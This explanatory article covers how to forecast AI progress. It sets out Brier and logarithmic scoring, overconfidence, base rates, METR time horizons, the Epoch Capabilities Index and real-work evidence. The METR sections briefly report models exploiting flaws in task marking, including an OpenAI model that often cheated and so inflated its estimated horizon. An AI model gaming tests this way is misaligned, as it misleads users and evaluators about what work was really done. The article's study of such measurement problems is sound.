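# Judging the pace of AI progress and how prepared organisations are for its risks

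## What does it mean to be well calibrated about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Companies, governments and individuals have to make decisions about AI long before they know how it will turn out. A parliament writes rules for systems that nobody has built yet, a developer decides how much to spend on safeguards, and a student chooses a profession. Each of these decisions relies on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Most of the decisions depend on how quickly AI gains abilities and on preparedness, which is an organisation's ability to foresee, detect, contain and recover from harm by AI.

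A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Meteorologists and psychologists developed the tools for checking this, using forecasts of rain, book sales and elections. The same arithmetic works for any event that either happens or does not, including events in AI.

### Four questions that need separate answers

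Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between what AI can do now, how fast that is changing, how much harm could follow, and how ready organisations are for it. Testing can show what AI can do now. Estimating the rate of change takes at least two measurements on the same scale, and projecting it forward takes an assumption about whether the trend will hold. Harm depends on who uses the systems, what they use them for, and what could prevent it. Judging readiness means looking at the organisation itself, because a firm can use AI in every department without knowing what it would do if a system went wrong.

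Whether AI systems will gain a dangerous capability, whether people will misuse it and whether defences will hold are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI systems will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided within three years. If they can, she gives a 30% chance that somebody will use them for it on a large scale, and if somebody does, a 50% chance that defenders will fail to contain it. Her probability of an uncontained attack by this route is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. Making the capability certain raises that only to 15%, while cutting the defenders' chance of failure from 50% to 10% lowers it to 2.4%. A critic who finds 12% absurd might be disputing the capability, the use or the defence, and until he says which, the two of them may be arguing about different things. Someone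 can also coherently expect very fast progress and little harm, or slow progress and a good deal of harm from systems that already exist.

### Probabilities, dates and intervals

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that someone can later check. For example, a forecast might give a 70% chance that a regulator approves a particular type of drug by the end of 2028. "AI will probably transform medicine" gives no number and is too vague to check. Many questions about AI are about when something will happen, and a full forecast for these spreads probability over the possible years. The table below gives an invented example for the year in which AI first passes a well-defined milestone.

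| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 18% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 8% | 55% |
| 2032–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 13% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode is the most probable year, here 2028. The median is the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, here 2031. An interval is a range of dates with a stated probability of containing the answer, here 80% for 2028 to 2045.

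The mode and median of this one person's forecast differ by three years. Forecasts for future technologies tend to have this lopsided shape because an event cannot happen earlier than now but can happen very late or never, and that long tail pulls the median past the mode. A newspaper that prints "expert predicts 2028" is reporting the mode. The same expert gives a 74% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of 2028, so missing that date would hardly refute her forecast. Such forecasts also need a clear definition of the milestone, which is one reason forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work) are so hard to score.

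### The Brier score and its parts

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into gaming the grade. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

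where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

Three forecasters each predict the same ten events, seven of which happen. Forecaster A gives 70% every time. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is 0.09 for each of the seven events that happen and 0.49 for each of the other three, so her score, the average, is 0.21. Forecaster B gives 95% every time and scores 0.2725, almost all of it from the three events that don't happen, where her squared gap is 0.9025 each. She would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Forecaster C gives 90% to the seven events that happen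 and 10% to the three that don't. Her gap is 0.1 on every event, so she scores 0.01.

These totals do not yet show what each of them did well or badly. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into three terms, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas for yes-or-no events. The meteorologists' names for the terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In the vocabulary that psychologists prefer, the split reads

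Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping the forecaster's predictions by their stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over the groups, with larger groups counting for more. Discrimination is the squared gap between the share that happened in each group and the share that happened overall, averaged in the same way. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes discrimination as the habit of assigning larger probabilities to outcomes that happen than to those that do not. Base uncertainty depends only on the events. If the overall share is 0.7, base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for every forecaster.

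| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% each time) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B (95% each time) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| C (90% or 10%) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which events will happen. Forecaster C is by far the most useful of the three, even though she is slightly miscalibrated because all her 90% claims came true and all her 10% claims failed. Similarly, someone who learned that about 70% of a laboratory's announced products arrive on time, and then gave every product a 70% chance, would be honest and calibrated but would not help anyone decide which product to plan around.

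Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, point out that a statistician can always correct calibration after the fact, but that no such correction improves discrimination. If B's clients notice that she is right only 70% of the time when she says 95%, they can relabel those answers as 70%, which makes them equivalent to A's. They can't turn A's answers into C's this way, because A's are all identical.

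How skilled a forecaster looks depends on the baseline. In Brier's table of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so he clearly knew something about the individual days. But Siegert warns that the average frequency is often too easy a baseline to beat when the data have a trend. In his example, which uses forecasts of European summer temperatures, the discrimination term drops by nearly half when the baseline is last year's temperature instead of the long-run average. AI has had a strong upward trend for years, so a forecaster who says that next year's systems will beat this year's deserves credit only for what she adds to a simple extension of that trend.

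Ten events are also a very small sample. If A's 70% were exactly right for ten independent events, exactly seven would happen only about 27% of the time, so his calibration error of zero is partly luck. The evidence against B is much stronger, because if her 95% were right, three or more failures in ten would occur only about once in ninety tries. A short record can therefore be enough to show gross overconfidence, but showing good calibration takes a much longer one. Questions about AI are also seldom independent. If the whole field sped up, ten questions about ten different tests would all resolve to "yes" together, and the answers would then provide little more information than two or three independent ones.

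Merkle and Hartman note that the usual way of splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination assumes repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain or no rain, and that a tournament mixing elections, wars and epidemics violates this assumption. A list of AI questions that mixes test scores, laws and accidents does too. The plain Brier score still works for mixed questions, but the split then depends partly on how the analyst codes them.

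### Why honesty pays under a good score

Brier complained that under many grading schemes forecasters ended up "hedging" or "playing the system", and stated something other than what they believed. His own score removes the temptation, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and costs her (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and costs her q². Her expected score is

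p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the second term. The first is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so she gets the best expected result by reporting honestly, and shading her report up or down makes it worse.

Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. Take one that charges the plain gap instead of its square. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects to pay 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she reports 100% she expects to pay only 0.3. The rule rewards her for false certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general term: a score is strictly proper if reporting one's actual belief is the only way to get the best expected score. (They count higher values as better. Most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), turns the sign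 round and counts lower as better, as with the Brier score here.)

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p but reports q, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest only when q = p. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3, a figure also given in the teaching text *Scoring Rules*. At 1% the penalty is 4.6 and at 0.1% it is 6.9, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98 to 0.998. The choice between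 the scores matters most for rare disasters, where the difference between a chance of one in a hundred and one in a thousand may decide what a government should spend but barely changes the Brier score.

The proofs apply to a forecaster who cares about her expected score. A commentator who becomes famous when a bold claim comes true and is forgotten when it fails has incentives much closer to those of the rule that rewards false certainty.

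### Overconfidence

People's stated confidence usually exceeds their accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) summarised studies in which people gave ranges for unknown quantities, aiming to be 98% sure that each range contained the true value. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but typically more than 25% did. People missed more often when they knew less about the subject. For the air distance between London and Tel Aviv, 15% of the ranges missed the true value. For the distance between New Delhi and Peking, which is about the same but was less familiar to the respondents, 28% missed. The respondents gave wider ranges for the less familiar pair, but not nearly wide enough.

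Kahneman and Tversky trace this to several habits. A person settles on a best guess and then sets the limits too close to it. She draws almost as much confidence from thin evidence as from good evidence, and more from a little evidence that agrees than from a lot that is mixed. She also assumes normal conditions without mentioning it, so that war, depression or sabotage falls outside her range altogether. That last habit seems to me the most dangerous one for AI, hmm

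[Correction: the unfinished sentence above, beginning "That last habit", is a drafting slip. It should read: "That last habit matters a great deal for AI, where a forecast that simply extends a trend takes for granted the supply of chips, money and electricity."]

Kahneman and Tversky also report that telling people to widen their ranges does little good. Practice with quick feedback helps more. When weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature, the actual temperature fell outside them about as often as the forecasters said it would, because they saw similar patterns repeatedly and learned the result within a day.

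Over almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock asked political experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of an event, then scored them on calibration and discrimination, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of his 2005 study. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts were persistently overconfident, and that people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those forecasting within it.

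Moore, Tetlock and colleagues then tested whether better conditions would improve calibration. They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 geopolitical questions over three years. Overconfidence was only 3%, and 1% among forecasters who had both training and a team. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. These results are encouraging for AI questions that resolve within months, such as next spring's test scores. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2045, because those forecasters will wait two decades for feedback.

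### Base rates, and the inside and outside view

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, showed how readily people ignore it when they have a description of the individual case. They gave participants short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told one group that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By the rules of probability, a person who answers 50% with the first pool should answer about 84% for the same description with the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%. Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no description, but ignored it when given one that contained nothing relevant.

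In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls being on a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel. The members privately estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years, but finishing took eight. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable groups. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but had still given an estimate in line with everyone else's.

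The team had taken the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because that view ties predictions to plans and scenarios. A plan can fail in many ways, each improbable, and forecasters can easily miss their combined probability. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in his own case a fluke, and argues for the outside view because it can generally show roughly where the answer lies.

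The two views can be combined. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If he can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, they give his judgement a weight of 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. If he can't tell the books apart at all, his forecast should be 4,000. They suggest this procedure but say nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

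The hard step in forecasting AI from similar cases is choosing the cases. A developer's earlier announcements are the obvious reference class for judging whether it will meet an announced release date. But a forecast of whether AI will transform the economy within ten years could draw on earlier technologies such as electricity, earlier predictions about AI, or the recent run of measured progress. These classes lead to different answers, and taking "the outside view" does not settle which one to use. Partly for this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 for dropping the terms "inside view" and "outside view". The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes his proposal and the several senses in which people use the terms. A forecaster can answer the objection by naming the class, giving its base rate and explaining how far the present case departs from it. A critic who thinks electricity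 is a better comparison than the recent trend can then say so, and both can work out how much of their disagreement comes from that choice.

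## How is the pace of AI progress measured?

Forecasts that extrapolate from recent AI progress depend on how that progress was measured. Most published figures come from single tests, estimates of how long a task AI can complete, and an index that combines many tests. All show fast progress, but the rates differ enough to change a plan.

### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. A tester runs a model on every problem and reports the share it solved. A score of 60% on 500 problems means only that the model solved 300 of them in one particular set-up. Anyone who draws a broader conclusion from the score is assuming that the problems resemble the work they care about, that the marking is correct, and that the answers were not in the model's training data.

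These assumptions failed for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers used for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. When two models near the top of such a test differ by three points, the scores alone can't show whether the higher-scoring model is better at programming.

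A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Progress on the test was clearly very large, but the difference between the scores is not an exact measure of it because they come from different versions of the set. The 2025 version had 50 problems and the 2026 version had 43, after Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The set also cannot measure further progress, because a model slightly better than Astra and one far better would both score close to 100%.

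A model's score also depends on the software around it, which testers call a harness. The harness passes the problem to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 its maintainer, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A buyer who will use OpenAI's features may care about the 99.9%, but someone comparing developers' models needs the score from the standard harness, because otherwise differences in software would affect the comparison. The best score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.5%, and comparing that with 99.9% would credit the model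 with a gain that came partly from the harness.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores from successive tests can't be joined into one long trend, because each test covers a narrow range of difficulty and then saturates.

### The time horizon, step by step

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed easy and hard tasks on one scale by how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task on this scale that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

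The first step is choosing the tasks. The January 2026 suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result.

METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for times of two and eight hours, that is four hours). Leaving out people who gave up probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the people are new to each project, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR uses estimates for tasks where it has no reliable human times. This affects the longest tasks most, as METR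 has timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it about six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the probability of success against the logarithm of human time. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

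odds of success = (H / t)^k

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance.

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks, and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The data fall far short of supporting that last figure, and METR declines to report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the answer. Still, the figure shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that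 has to be right nearly every time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR ran GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't cover other kinds of intellectual work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

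### What the series shows, and where it runs out

The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 table. The GPT models and o3 are OpenAI's, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
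| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too high for the suite |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty added to stop a curve from following noise. The correction lowered recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat high. Some estimates had already changed by more than that in January, when METR replaced its older suite of 170 tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

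In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) draws attention to the Opus 4.6 interval of 5 to 66 hours, which spans a factor of 13. The method needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures determine where the curve drops through 50%. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When a model solves most of the long tasks, a few results determine where the curve crosses 50%, and the human times for most of those tasks are estimates. METR has therefore called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it was using. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

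Scoring rules can matter even more than the choice of tasks. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored. Counting a cheating run as a failure reflects what a user would have received, but may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the run as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving such runs out can also bias the result, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. That is over a year of progress even at the fastest growth rate METR has published, so METR had good reason to say the figures were not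 robust.

METR released a new version of its test suite on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

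### Which doubling time?

METR's original estimate was that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. One version of the fit gives 207 days, and the January 2026 version gives 196. In that same January analysis the doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. An analyst who extends one of these trends uses

horizon after t days = starting horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

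Starting from 12 hours, a 207-day doubling time gives about 41 hours after one year, roughly one working week. An 89-day doubling time gives about 206 hours, or five working weeks. After two years the figures are about 138 hours and 3,500 hours, so one forecaster expects AI to complete a three-week project and the other expects nearly two years' work. Their forecasts use the same starting point and formula, and differ only in which years of data they fit.

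Which window to use depends on why progress sped up. The long window has more data and depends less on any single model, and it makes sense if the recent pace is a temporary burst. The short window makes sense if developers have permanently changed how they train models. From late 2024 they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works well for programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

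Part of the burst may also come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Moving a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easier range mostly in 2024, which would make growth since then look faster than it was.

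This can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under a year later, a doubling about every 97 days. Using the lower end of the Opus 4.6 interval gives a doubling time of 149 days, and using the upper end gives 57 days. All three rates are faster than the long-run trend.

GPT-6 Astra, released about 210 days after Opus 4.6, provides a rough check. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the slow trend would put Astra at about 24 hours and the fast trend at about 62. A 40-hour working week lies between them and implies a doubling time of about four months. This is weak evidence because METR changed its tasks in between and the starting figure is very uncertain, but it gives some reason to doubt forecasts that rely on either extreme.

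### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different route to a long trend. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, combined from many benchmarks, and does not need human times. It starts from a table of models and their benchmark scores, with many gaps, because no model has taken every test. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form,

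expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. The difficulties therefore come from the models' results: a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can continue after the old one saturates.

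In an invented example, an easy benchmark has difficulty 140, a hard one has difficulty 165, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with capability 150 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model with capability 160 should score 88% and 38%. The ten-point gain in capability adds 15 percentage points to one score and 20 to the other, which is why the index can summarise progress that looks uneven across separate tests.

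The leading score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies about eight points a year before that. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's models have recently improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the index, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Progress since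 2024 thus looks steady but clearly faster than before.

An ECI score can't be converted directly into a task length or a share of human ability, because its zero point and unit size are conventions. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is not necessarily as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. If he is right, "90% faster" describes the index, and applying it to capability in general requires a further assumption. The objection applies equally to treating a flattening curve as evidence of a slowdown. It has less force against the time horizon, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. However, Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of human time are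 not equally hard for AI.

The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well on the recent rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that, among the models METR measured, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every 4.3 months. This is only partial confirmation, because both measures lean towards work that a program can mark. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four metrics and found one on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that WeirdML V2 had too little early data to rule out an acceleration there, and that the speed-up may not extend to work whose quality is harder to check.

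### Evidence from real work

Since September 2026 OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) succeed at its researchers' work. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

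METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the calculation. But they suggest that people looking at the same company can disagree about its progress because agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short ones changed little.

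Naam's estimate also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon in real use at about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for impossible requests and broken tools, and Google's at about nine. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and he argues that the gap is widening. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold or fourfold gap. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports. Progress would be understated if researchers handed over harder work as models improved, and overstated if they learned which jobs the agents do well.

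Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores.

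A Princeton-led team set a harder test. It gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and that they spent less than half of their budget for model use before stopping. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. The record of the agents' decisions is better evidence than the verdicts, because it shows specific failures that a reader can check.

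In another METR experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports figures between zero and $3,300 for the budget at which an agent stops being cheaper than a human. Two older models made no gains that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were worth using for small improvements but not for a long campaign.

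Gains in finished products are smaller still. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what software to build, review it and find users. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Adoption and profit depend on budgets, law and habit as well as on what AI can do, so slow adoption is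 poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

### Do benchmarks overstate progress?

The critics have a strong case about the level of ability. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes much of the point about the tasks in its own paper, acknowledging that a program marks them all, that they involve no other people or agents, and that mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that success fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't show that AI can do a week of an experienced employee's job.

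In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus raised a different objection, that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. People can read a clock in a moment, but R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model on one test read only 50.1% of clocks correctly, against 90.1% for people. Fithian's analysis supports Marcus for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time predicts almost nothing about difficulty for AI. Outside that range, longer tasks are consistently harder for AI, so the objection does not justify rejecting the measure altogether, at least for software.

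The defenders have a better case on the direction and speed of change. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting levels. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks also roughly doubled in seven months. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, though they build the product themselves.

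The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays the same size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a 3.6-month doubling time, real-work horizons would reach the benchmark's present level about 18 months late, and a forecaster could move her dates later by that much. But if real-work horizons double every five months while benchmark horizons double every 3.6, the gap nearly doubles each year, and the delay grows with it. At 80% success, the OpenAI figures suggest the gap grows much faster. They cover one company over seven months, with a changing mix of tasks. That is too little to show whether reliability is falling steadily behind the ability to complete a task half the time or only improves later.

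## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what would follow?

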